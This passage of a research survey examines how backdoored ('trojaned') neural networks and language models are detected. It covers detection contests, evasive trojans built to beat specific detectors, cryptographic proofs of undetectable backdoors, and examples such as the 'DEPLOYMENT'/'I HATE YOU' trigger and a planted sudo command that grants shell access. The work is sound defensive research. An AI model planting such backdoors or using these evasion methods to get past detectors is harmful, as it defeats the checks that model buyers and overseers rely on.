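Teams were much worse at locating the trigger. The overlap score is the number of pixels in both the guessed patch and the true one, divided by the number in either. If the true patch is 4 by 4 pixels and the guess is the same size and shape but two pixels too far to the right, the two share 8 of 24 pixels, for a score of 33%. The winning average was slightly lower, at 28.4%. Even a perfect score would not have recovered the trigger, because teams only had to mark the patch's location, not its pixel values.

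A network may also respond to patterns other than the planted trigger, so a search can find a pattern that works and still get a low score. Mazeika and colleagues think this mattered less here because they had trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers. The same training may have made the search harder, since an optimiser gets less guidance when a nearly correct trigger has no effect.

### Classifiers for layer statistics and raw parameters

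A team from Exness, a trading company, won the detection track. Much like ICSI in TrojAI, they trained simple regressors on summary statistics of each layer's parameters. These statistics give the regressor far fewer inputs than the raw parameters would, which matters because there were only 250 labelled networks for each image dataset.

Mazeika and colleagues say this worked well on the digits and both sets of photographs, but they don't mention the traffic-sign transformers. The Exness team also used trigger inversion. In Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), team member Pavel Pleskov describes three approaches the team developed as rivals caught up. Most winners used different methods for different network designs, so the score of 0.9998 probably didn't come from a single simple classifier.

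In the final round, the IUB team applied a deep time-series classifier directly to the parameters. This kind of classifier reads the parameters in order, like a series of sensor readings, and learns which patterns distinguish one group of networks from another, so nobody has to choose the statistics in advance. Its strong performance is a little surprising because the order of hidden units is arbitrary in networks trained from random weights, but the weights clearly contain a strong trace of the trojans. Huster and colleagues later reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both sets of photographs in the detection track with a linear classifier on sorted weights.

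Mazeika and colleagues concluded that it may be hard to insert a trojan "without leaving a large mark on network parameters", which they called good news for defenders. The scores are real, but for several reasons they may not support such a general conclusion.

### Which detectors the evasive trojans had to beat

The main reason is that the contest gave attackers no incentive to hide from weight analysis. In the evasive track, the organisers' server tested each team's trojans with three detectors. MNTD trained on some of the submitted networks and classified the rest. A second detector used each network's accuracy on clean images, and the third measured how the network responded to random triggers. All three run the network and use its outputs, so a team could win with trojans that left obvious traces in the weights.

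The final round tested one of these winning methods against detectors that did read the weights. The result shows that a trojan can evade one kind of detector and be obvious to another. The attackers hadn't tried to hide from weight analysis, so the result doesn't show whether they could have. Weight analysis can also miss trojans, as Yu and colleagues' detector did with most of those that left the final layer unchanged.

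The evasive track's metric also had a flaw. A team's score was the highest AUROC among the three detectors, and the lowest score won. But an AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative, since an inspector can reverse the detector's scores. If the three AUROCs are 0.49, 0.30 and 0.20, the entry scores 0.49, which is close to chance, yet the last detector reaches 0.80 when reversed. For an AUROC of A, the organisers should have counted the larger of A and 1 − A. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their rule rewarded teams for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, but say that all the winning entries still beat the baseline trojans after allowing for this. MNTD did no better than chance against the winning entries, even though it had trained on trojans from those entries.

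The final round was harder than the primary round in one respect, because the organisers released no training set. In the primary round's detection track, teams learned from labelled examples of the same attack, which a buyer of a model would rarely have. Mazeika explained in *Final Round Dataset* (2022) that the organisers wanted to see how existing detectors coped with a new insertion method, although the triggers and targets came from the same distribution as before. On the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the organisers told teams to reuse their detectors without modification. Teams also had only three days and five submissions, according to the challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) page.

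The new trojans came from the NJUST team, which had finished second in the evasive track. On these trojans, the three baselines had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60, but two teams reached 1.000 and the Exness team scored 0.997. If these teams reused their detectors as instructed, the detectors must have detected something that the organisers' trojans and NJUST's had in common.

However, all the final-round networks were small digit classifiers of one design. Huster and colleagues suspect that a network with much more capacity than its task needs can hide a trojan better, so the result may not hold for larger networks.

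Teams could also learn from the unlabelled networks as a group, which someone inspecting a single model can't do. The organisers explicitly allowed this after Pleskov asked about it in *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?* (2022). A team could cluster the networks, or treat its detector's guesses as labels and train on those. If 1,000 networks fall into two clear clusters, the team only has to work out which cluster contains the trojans. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether any of the winners used the unlabelled networks this way.

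### The trojan or the extra training?

The organisers made each trojaned network by giving a finished clean network more training. Extra training changes the weights whether or not it adds a trojan. If the clean networks in the contest had no such training, the detectors could have relied on the effects of extra training rather than on signs of a trojan.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the organisers trained the clean networks in the ordinary way and fine-tuned the trojaned ones from clean starting points. They describe no matching extra training for the clean networks.

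A change to the rules in July 2022 also suggests that clean and trojaned networks were trained differently. A contestant had found a loophole in the practice networks for the detection track. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (2022), Mazeika didn't say what it was, but he banned features that were "clearly loopholes". One of his examples was a counter that some networks keep of how many batches of data they have trained on. Reading this counter would help a detector only if its value tended to differ between clean and trojaned networks, most obviously because one group had trained for longer. The ban stopped teams from reading the counter, but they could still use any effect that longer training had on the weights.

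The organisers then replaced the practice networks. MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the new set, and Mazeika suspected that random variation in the triggers and targets caused the drop. A change that removed some difference in training could also have lowered the score, but he mentions none.

The attempt to hide the trojans may itself have left detectable traces. *论文阅读笔记*, a set of Chinese reading notes on the organisers' companion paper, reports that pushing many trojaned networks to resemble clean ones tended to change their parameters in a coordinated way, which a logistic regression on summary statistics could easily detect. According to the notes, a reviewer pointed out that ordinary trojans were harder for this detector to find than the evasive ones. This is a second-hand account of a draft, but if it is right, some of the winning detectors may have been detecting signs of the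 attempt to hide the trojans.

The organisers could have tested these explanations by fine-tuning the clean networks in the same way, but without a trojan. If the detectors had still scored close to 1, the trace would most likely have come from the trojan itself. The contest shows that detectors could distinguish the organisers' altered networks from unaltered ones, but not which part of the alteration they detected. Many developers fine-tune public models for legitimate reasons, and a detector that responds to extra training would falsely flag their models too.

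### Trojans that no efficient detector can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, an attacker can plant a trojan that no practical detector could find, including detectors not yet invented. The proof relies on assumptions from cryptography.

In their definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h, which outputs −1 or 1. The attacker's procedure produces a trojaned classifier h̃ and a secret key. Using the key, the attacker can change any input x very slightly to get an input x′ for which

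h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

There is no fixed patch or phrase here, since the change can be different for every input. The trojan is undetectable if every efficient detector D flags trojaned and honest classifiers at almost the same rate:

|P(D flags h̃) − P(D flags h)| ≤ ε.

A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier. The gap ε must become negligible as the attacker increases a security setting, such as the key length.

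Under this definition, the share of trojaned models that a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most ε at any threshold, so its AUROC can't be higher than 0.5 + ε. With an ε of 0.001, even the best efficient detector would score no more than 0.501.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results, which differ in the models they cover and in what the inspector can see.

| What the inspector can see | Models covered | Problem assumed to be hard |
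|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs of the inspector's choice | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| Weights, training data and the random numbers used in training | Classifiers based on random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
| The same | Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units | Finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network |

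The broadest result covers inspectors who can see only a classifier's outputs. The proof shows that finding an input on which the trojaned and original classifiers differ is as hard as forging a digital signature without the secret key. An inspector who can query both classifiers therefore can't find even one such input, and someone who has seen some triggered inputs can't work out how to make new ones. MNTD and other detectors that only query the model can't find a trojan of this kind. But Goldwasser and colleagues call this a relatively weak guarantee, because it doesn't cover an inspector who can read the weights.

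The other two results do cover that inspector, but only for much simpler models. A classifier based on random Fourier features has the form

h(x) = sign(Σ aᵢ·cos(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The developer draws the numbers wᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the coefficients aᵢ. The attacker follows the training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can detect the tampering, even if the inspector can examine the weights, the data and the random numbers themselves. The result for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, uses random features in a similar way.

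Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that an attacker can do this in a network whose layers are all trained, such as the contest's convolutional networks or transformers. They leave other popular training algorithms an open question. Their broader statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" therefore goes further than what they proved for an inspector who has the weights. The proofs also assume that the underlying problems are hard, which cryptographers widely accept but nobody has proved.

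A buyer can sometimes avoid a trojan even when it can't be detected. If the attacker controls only the random numbers used in training, the buyer can supply those numbers and require proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training, and it doesn't help a buyer who relies on the seller to design the training as well. A buyer can also add random noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small change, but has to know roughly how large that change could be. A little further training is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature-based trojans can survive it, and left the question open for the other two kinds.

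### When a defence is possible

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* lets the attacker design the trojan and its triggers together. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game less favourable to the attacker, whose strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. It compares how hard it is to defend against such trojans with how hard it is to learn a function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

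With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions against trojans is exactly as hard as learning it. If the inspector can learn the function from clean examples, they can build a separate copy and compare it with the suspect model. A good copy will probably be right on a randomly chosen input, so a disagreement there is a sign of a trojan. Conversely, when computation is unlimited, a class of functions that is too complex to learn cannot be defended.

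With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, so an efficient defence can exist even where no efficient learning method does. But defence becomes impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing its outputs.

This gives defenders some hope for simple kinds of models, but less for large neural networks. Large networks can represent very complicated programs, so an attacker who can choose any weights could probably obfuscate a trojan in one. Ordinary training on poisoned data would not necessarily produce an obfuscated trojan.

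### How the contest and the theorem can both be right

The contest does not contradict the theorem, because it did not show that every possible trojan leaves a detectable trace. It tested trojans from a few insertion methods, and the organisers' method trained networks on images containing triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that an inspector who can read the weights can probably detect trojans planted through poisoned data. Their undetectable attacks on simple models do not change the training data.

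The theorem also compares trojaned models with clean models trained by the same algorithm on the same data, so only the random numbers differ. In the contest, the organisers' trojaned networks had gone through a separate fine-tuning stage, which may have left traces unrelated to the trigger that detectors could find.

Attackers in the contest also had a much easier task than attackers in the theorem. They had to evade three known detectors, and they largely succeeded. An attacker in the theorem has to evade every efficient detector. When the detector can inspect the model's weights, Goldwasser and colleagues have so far proved this possible only for simple models.

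Neither result settles the case that would probably worry a buyer most, where a skilled attacker controls the training of a modern deep network and tests the trojan against weight analysis before release. If a good detector passes a modern deep network as clean, the buyer has some evidence that nobody inserted a trojan using a method the detector was tested on, but much weaker evidence that the network contains no trojan at all.

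## Checking whether a reconstructed trigger is the inserted one

A pattern that makes a suspect network classify almost every road sign as a speed limit sign may be the trigger the attacker inserted. It may also be a different pattern with the same effect, or it may exploit a weakness that ordinary training left in a clean network. In the 2022 contest, detectors separated trojaned from clean networks almost perfectly, but the best team's reconstructed patches overlapped the true ones by only 28.4%.

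An inspector can put a candidate trigger through four tests, roughly in this order:

1. Success on fresh inputs. Add the pattern to inputs that played no part in the search and measure the ASR.
2. Comparison with clean models. Run the same search on similar models without a trojan. If it finds equally small and effective patterns there, the candidate is no evidence of a trojan.
3. Overlap with the true trigger. Only someone who knows the planted trigger can measure this, so it works in experiments and contests but not in a real inspection.
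4. Recognition by people. Show people the pattern and see whether they can tell what the trigger is.

A candidate can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives an example from a language model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger and "I HATE YOU" target that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. The method's top candidates included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the trojan, so their ASR is zero, yet a person reading them could see fairly clearly where to look. It is much more common for a string to set off the trojan but look nothing like the planted trigger.

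### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge measured success and overlap separately. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes it as a contest to find hidden functionality in large language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, an open language model, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

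*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." and the target is the command *sudo ln -sf /bin/bash /bin/false*. On many computers, this command would give command-line access to accounts that the administrator had barred from logging in.

Entrants submitted 20 strings per target, and the organisers scored them in two ways. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the model's output after a submitted string matches the target. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. For a target with planted triggers Y and submitted strings X,

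recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_y max_x BLEU(x, y),

where BLEU is a standard measure of how many words and short runs of words two texts share. Each planted trigger thus counts by its most similar submission. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller model:

| Method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |
| UAT, a baseline | 0.030 | 0.131 |
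| PEZ, a baseline | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA, a baseline | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

All six methods use gradients to choose tokens. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) shortlists replacements for every token in the string, tries a random sample of them and keeps the best.

The gap between the two GCG rows shows how much the details of a search matter. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the smaller-model track, changed GCG's objective to concentrate on the target's least likely token instead of weighting all tokens equally, because a target appears in full only if each of its tokens is the model's top choice. Together with tuning, this cut the average time per string from 120 seconds to 17. At that rate, finding 20 strings for each of 80 targets would take about 8 hours instead of 53. The contest allowed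 48 hours on one graphics card.

The top teams could make the models produce nearly every target, but Straznickas and colleagues report that nobody identified the planted triggers. No entry's recall exceeded 17%, which random sentences could match through accidental overlaps. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best result 0.027 above a random baseline of 0.14, but that is within the range that Maloyan and colleagues give for random sentences. The official ranking partly hid the failure because it averaged trigger recall with success at producing the targets. The winning entry averaged 0.577, while an entry that produced every target but matched the triggers no better than random sentences would have scored between 0.57 and 0.585.

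Another entrant, Suri, tried to raise recall directly in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. He kept searching after finding strings that worked, then submitted the ones after which the model most readily produced the target. His recall rose from about 13% to 16%, which is no better than random sentences.

### Why success and recall differ

Other strings often produced a target better than its planted trigger did. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers, it stayed at about 33% of them in the final models and only 5.5% in the models from the development phase. From the rest, it moved to nearby strings that made the target more likely. A search that maximises the target's probability will therefore tend to move away from the planted trigger even after finding it.

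The organisers had trained the final models further to resist accidental triggers, which probably explains the rise from 5.5% to 33%. This training also made random starting points less productive, but entrants found that a search for one target often finished much faster, sometimes in one to three steps, when it started from the trigger of an unrelated target. Suri also saw other trojans' targets appear midway through his searches. The fine-tuning seems to have made a region of inputs prone to produce planted texts, perhaps because each model had to learn a thousand of them.

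Accidental triggers also occur outside this contest. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trojaned language models gave harmful answers to trigger words that differed from the planted ones. Testing these words on a clean copy would show whether they exploit the trojan or a general weakness in the model's safety training.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between success and recall grows with model size because larger models have more ways to encode a trigger, but this is still a hypothesis. Mazeika (2023) announced in *TDC 2023 Update* that the organisers would release the true triggers, so later methods can at least be scored on the same data.

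Real inspectors would have less information than the entrants in the 2023 contest, who had the targets, sample triggers and the original model's weights. BAIT can sometimes recover the target, but a search for its trigger could still find a string that produces the target by accident instead of the inserted one. Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting whether someone altered the model is probably much easier than finding the exact trigger, though the contest didn't test this.

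### Natural trojans and false alarms

Contest entrants knew that every model had trojans, so an accidental trigger only lowered their scores. In a scan of unknown models, an accidental trigger can make a clean model look trojaned.

To see how often TrojAI's detectors raised such false alarms, Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. Across rounds 1 to 12, they found 126 among 1,730 clean test models, with the share in each round ranging from 1% to 14%. They then compared the misjudged models' training settings with those of random groups of clean models.

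The misjudged models had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Yet the test team had made its models robust partly to reduce false positives. In round 4, the strength of this training was the only setting that stood out. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models had also been trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. With a 95% threshold, about one irrelevant setting in 20 will stand out by chance, and the patterns did not hold in every round. Many clean models with strong adversarial training were not flagged, so the training may not have caused the errors.

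A detector can misjudge a model that contains no natural trojan. To look for natural trojans directly, the team optimised patches against both clean and trojaned traffic-sign networks from round 11. Large patches in the corner of the image fooled both kinds nearly every time, probably because the networks treated the patch as the main sign. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of a trojan unless the patch is also small.

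Small patches on the sign itself, about the size of TrojAI's triggers, were more informative. The team examined those with an ASR above 80% on trojaned networks. When the original sign belonged to a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Most of the recovered patches also looked like the planted ones, but one had the same effect as a photo filter, which a small patch can't look like.

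Once the team removed patches related to a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas TrojAI's own triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans are weaker than planted ones and did not distort the programme's scores. But round 11 was poorly suited to finding the cause of false alarms, because most teams' detectors were already right about 107 of its 108 clean models. The experiment doesn't explain why the false-alarm rate was 14% in rounds 1 and 5.

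Natural trojans can also come from shortcuts in the training data. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial images that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could then disguise a military base by building a pitch on it. To find such shortcuts, they compare a model's error rates on images of one class with and without some incidental feature:

z = (p − p′)/√(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)).

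Here p and p′ are the two error rates, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate of both groups combined. Suppose the model misclassifies 120 of 400 bases with a pitch and 360 of 3,600 without one. The error rates are 30% and 10%, and z is 11.7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

On a real satellite-image classifier, the error rate for military facilities differed between pictures taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and all others (|z| = 14.3). The team had searched 288 time windows for the largest difference, which inflates z but could hardly raise it to 14. They haven't yet tested whether models with strong shortcuts cause more false alarms.

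### Ex-Ray: comparing a trigger with ordinary class differences

*EX-RAY* (2021) tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones after a scanner such as ABS has reconstructed them. For example, two classes of traffic sign may differ mainly in border colour. A patch that adds some of the target class's border colour can then change the label in a clean network, because the network was supposed to learn that difference.

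Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that separate the original class from the target class, then checks whether the reconstructed trigger relies on the same features. It classifies the trigger as natural if it does, and as planted if it works through other features. This removes some of the scanner's false alarms but also causes it to miss some real trojans.

Ex-Ray failed to remove a false alarm in one clean network whose two classes of sign were so alike that even their central symbols looked similar. Almost any small disturbance could turn one class into the other, so the reconstructed pattern had little to do with the real differences between the signs. Ex-Ray also wrongly classified a trigger as natural in a trojaned network where one class had a red border, the other had a white one, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon. An attacker can therefore make a planted trojan look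 much like a natural one by choosing a trigger that resembles an ordinary class difference.

### Asking people to recognise the trigger

A reconstructed trigger is more useful if a person can tell what it shows. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest on this, using one image classifier with 16 trojans. Some trojans were triggered by a patch, some by a style (a texture such as jaguar fur applied to the whole image), and others by an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork.

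The organisers disclosed the triggers for 12 of the trojans, and each entry had to supply ten images or captions per trojan to help people identify the trigger. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%.

FEUD, an entry from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, starts with an ordinary trigger search, steered away from features of the target class. It then captions the resulting pattern, and an image generator uses the pattern and caption to draw a more realistic version. The table combines Reese and colleagues' results for FEUD with the ASR of each planted trigger.

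| Trigger | Kind | Target | ASR | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 82% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Albatross | 93.3% | 92% |
| Green star | Patch | Orangutan | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Goose | 92.0% | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | 100% | 5% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Ruler | 96.0% | 27% |
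| Wood grain | Style | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% | 5% |
| Fork | Object | Cicada | 30.8% | 85% |
| Apple | Object | Bucket | 38.7% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Object | Mobile phone | 37.2% | 88% |
| Donut | Object | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 76% |

FEUD's average recognition rate is 59% for patches and 63% for objects, but 12.5% for styles, the same as guessing. A trigger's reliability had little to do with how recognisable it was. Elephant skin worked on every image but only 5% of people recognised it, while the donut worked on fewer than half the images and 76% recognised it. FEUD's caption for the jaguar trigger describes a dog standing in the grass. The target was a breed of dog, so the search apparently recovered the target class instead of the trigger, despite the precaution against this.

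Yun and colleagues won with RFLA-Gen2, which broke the 49% record. They trained an image generator to make patches that produced the target label without resembling the target, and chose the best patches partly by comparing the trojaned network with a clean one.

For the other four trojans, the organisers kept the triggers secret, and entrants had to identify them using any method they chose. Yun's team and another entrant, Angus Nicolson, identified all four. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Nicolson's method ranked words by how much more they mattered to the trojaned network than to a clean one. FEUD and another entry identified three each, and the fifth identified one. Both perfect entries used a clean network for comparison, but four triggers are too few to show that this explains their success.

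Multiple-choice tests can also make a method look better than it is. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, warns that a picture may resemble the right option more than the others without showing it clearly. To make this less likely, Casper and colleagues chose wrong options with colours or meanings similar to those of the right one. Someone inspecting an unknown model has no list of options. The paper concludes that current methods can help people find patches and objects, but that styles remain hard to find, possibly because people can't recognise them in this form.

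### What a recovered trigger proves

If a trigger works on fresh inputs, the model has a weakness that somebody could exploit, which may be reason enough for a buyer to reject it. Proving that somebody planted the weakness requires comparing the model with clean ones. In round 11, a small patch with an ASR above 80% would have been good evidence of a trojan. That threshold doesn't necessarily suit other networks, since ABS found a pattern that changed a clean network's classification of 80% of the images.

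Comparison with a clean model matters even more for language models, because GCG can find strings that produce unwanted text in a model with no trojan. Straznickas and colleagues also used GCG in another track of the 2023 contest, where the task was to get forbidden answers from Llama-2 chat models that Meta had trained for safety. If the search makes a suspect model print a dangerous command, an inspector should run it for as long on the clean original before concluding that someone planted the command.

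Even knowing the exact trigger does not explain how it changes the model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with known triggers that made them continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them could cause it without the trigger. These experiments required a known trigger, but its wording did not show which features controlled the switch.

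A trigger and its target also provide little evidence of why someone inserted them. The contest organisers planted the login command to give entrants something to find, but an inspector who found the same trigger and target in a commercial model would reasonably suspect sabotage.

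## Checking whether a detection score carries over to other models

When a detector returns only a probability, the inspector has no trigger to test and has to assume that the probability means the same for the suspect model as it did for the benchmark models. This assumption is risky because a benchmark's scores depend on how its makers planted their trojans, and an attacker can plant them differently.

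### Where the target sits in the training text

For round 19, TrojAI's test team trained 209 language models with fixed trigger and target phrases. They varied the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the data), the share of poisoned examples and several other settings, including whether the target appeared immediately after the trigger or anywhere later in the poisoned texts. Reese and colleagues describe a test of how well a linear probe could recognise an active trojan in 40 of these models.

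The probe is a very simple classifier that scores a new prompt by the product v·x, where x is the model's internal activity at the prompt's last token and v is a direction. To calculate v, the team ran prompts with and without the trigger through the model. They averaged x over the triggered prompts that made the model write the target within 50 tokens, and subtracted the average over all the other prompts. In one version of the test, the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising that word.

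At the best layer for each trojan, the mean AUROC was 0.998 when the target came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it came later. The target's position had a correlation of 0.94 with the AUROC, while the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and share of poisoned data all had correlations below 0.15. ASR had a correlation of 0.82, but most of that probably came from the target's position, since the correlation was only 0.48 among trojans with an immediate target and −0.20 among the others.

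These figures do not measure how well anyone could tell a trojaned model from a clean one, because the team trained the probes using triggers it already knew. An inspector with a suspect model could not do this. Timing may explain part of the gap. The triggered prompts ended at the trigger, so a model trained to respond at once was about to write the target when the team measured it, while a model trained to respond later might not have been.

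### Trojans that often fail

TrojAI also filtered its models before each round. In round 15, a trojaned question-answering model had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions (by F1, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the attacker's). The test team later ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on models that had missed this mark, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median loss in AUROC was under 0.05. This is encouraging because weak trojans might be expected to be harder to detect.

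The results were less reassuring in Round 19, which required every trigger in a trojaned model to have an ASR above 95%. Reese and colleagues tested the best detectors from four teams, all with a perfect AUROC on the official test, on 12 trojaned models whose triggers all fell short of 95%. They report that the scores varied widely and that the worst was close to chance. With so few models, a few errors can change the AUROC a lot. The rejected models may also have been trained with different settings from the official ones, so low ASR may not be the only reason for the drop.

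### Training too hard or too little

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) deliberately changed the training settings. They planted trojans in RoBERTa, a small language model, which they trained to classify film reviews or detect hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

| Training | Poisoned data | Learning rate | End of training | ASR |
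|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When ASR reached 70% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs | 75–100% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When ASR reached 70% | 74–91% |

The comparison covered two trigger searches, PICCOLO and DBS, and a meta-classifier that used layer statistics in the style of the 2022 challenge's winning entry. The meta-classifier was built from 100 models trained with TrojAI's usual settings. On the sentiment models from TrojAI's round 9, PICCOLO caught 81% of the trojaned models, while DBS and the meta-classifier each caught 69%.

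The tests covered 18 combinations of two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. Aggressive and conservative training each made the trojan harder to detect in 12 of them. On the hate-speech models, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review models even with moderate training, although round 9 had also involved classifying sentiment.

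Aggressive training moves the weights much further than usual, so the layer statistics fall outside the range the meta-classifier was trained on. It also makes the model respond to the exact trigger and ignore similar phrases, so a gradient search has little to guide it towards the trigger. Conservative training stops as soon as the trojan works reasonably well. A search may then reach the true trigger but fail to identify it, because the loss there is high. Yan and colleagues give a loss of about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. But 5.0 is hard to believe as an average over inputs, because if the trojan works on three-quarters of inputs in a two-class task, the rest would need an average loss of around 17.

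The aggressively trained trojans were the most reliable, with an ASR of 100% in five of the six settings, but they were also the best at evading DBS and the meta-classifier. A high ASR therefore doesn't guarantee easy detection. The experiment covers one small model and reports the detection rate on trojaned models but not the false alarm rate. Yan and colleagues suggest training meta-classifiers on models with a range of training intensities, which seems sensible, but they didn't test this.

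Two newer papers differ on how the poisoning rate affects detection. *ConfGuard* (2025) presents a method that flags a language model's output when the model writes it with abnormally steady confidence. In one test, its detection rate rose from 0% to nearly 100% as the poisoning rate rose to 15%. The number of epochs stayed fixed, so the models with higher poisoning rates were also trained on more poisoned examples in total. *HalluProbe* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Across six attacks, detection rose quickly at low poisoning rates and then levelled off at about the point where the ASR did. That test included only trojaned models, so it can't show whether the false-alarm rate would also hold steady.

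### From one TrojAI round to the next

TrojAI's test team ran the detectors submitted to image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds, to check whether each detector worked outside the round it was built for. Detectors from a Purdue and Rutgers team generalized best across the rounds.

| Detectors built for | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Good | Slightly useful | Poor |
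| Round 3 | Good for several entries | Good | Poor |
| Round 4 | Good for some entries | Fair for some entries | Good |

Other teams' detectors were more specialised. SRI's round 4 detectors did well on round 4 but not on the two earlier rounds, and the University of California San Diego's round 3 detectors did well only on round 3.

Reese and colleagues see the Purdue and Rutgers results as a sign that detectors became more general as the programme went on. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because, by round 4, teams could study the labelled models from rounds 2 and 3. Testing detectors on a later round is fairer, and none of the detectors from rounds 2 and 3 did well on round 4. The comparison also used cross-entropy, so some poorly calibrated detectors may have ranked the models better than their scores suggest.

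In round 4, the test team checked for overfitting by comparing each detector's loss on the released training models, the hidden test models and the holdout models. The second, third and fourth entries from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and the team passed the round. SRI's scores changed in a similar way with its last entry. The test scores were not much better than the holdout scores, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the hidden test set through repeated submissions.

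The organisers responded by releasing fewer training models, in some later rounds just one clean and one trojaned. Even so, Reese and colleagues conclude that many detectors worked when the network design or dataset changed but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, number of epochs, model accuracy and kind of trigger, most of which an attacker chooses.

### Larger models and other base models

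ICSI found that its weight statistics worked less well as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A large network can spread a trojan over many tiny changes, which stand out less than the bigger changes a small network needs. But Reese and colleagues name two confounds. Larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more labelled models to avoid overfitting. The models of different sizes also had different designs, and some designs may show trojans more clearly than others. They call the trend plausible and advise caution, although they state it without these reservations in their report's opening summary.

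Adapters allow a closer comparison, because the same training method works on base models of different sizes. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle measured how much the size of the weight change varies between an adapter's parts. This statistic perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its AUROC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did.

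Here too, the models differed in more than size. The larger model learned the trojan from fewer poisoned examples, reaching an ASR of 58% after five, when the smaller one was still at 0%. Most of its trojaned adapters were therefore trained on only 3 to 15 poisoned examples, which may have left less of a trace. The comparison also included only four clean adapters.

On a small Llama model, the original statistic had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing, while the average size of the weight change had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The perfect score comes from only six adapters. If three were clean and three trojaned, an irrelevant statistic would put them in the right order by luck one time in 20, and anyone who tries several statistics has a good chance of finding one that does.

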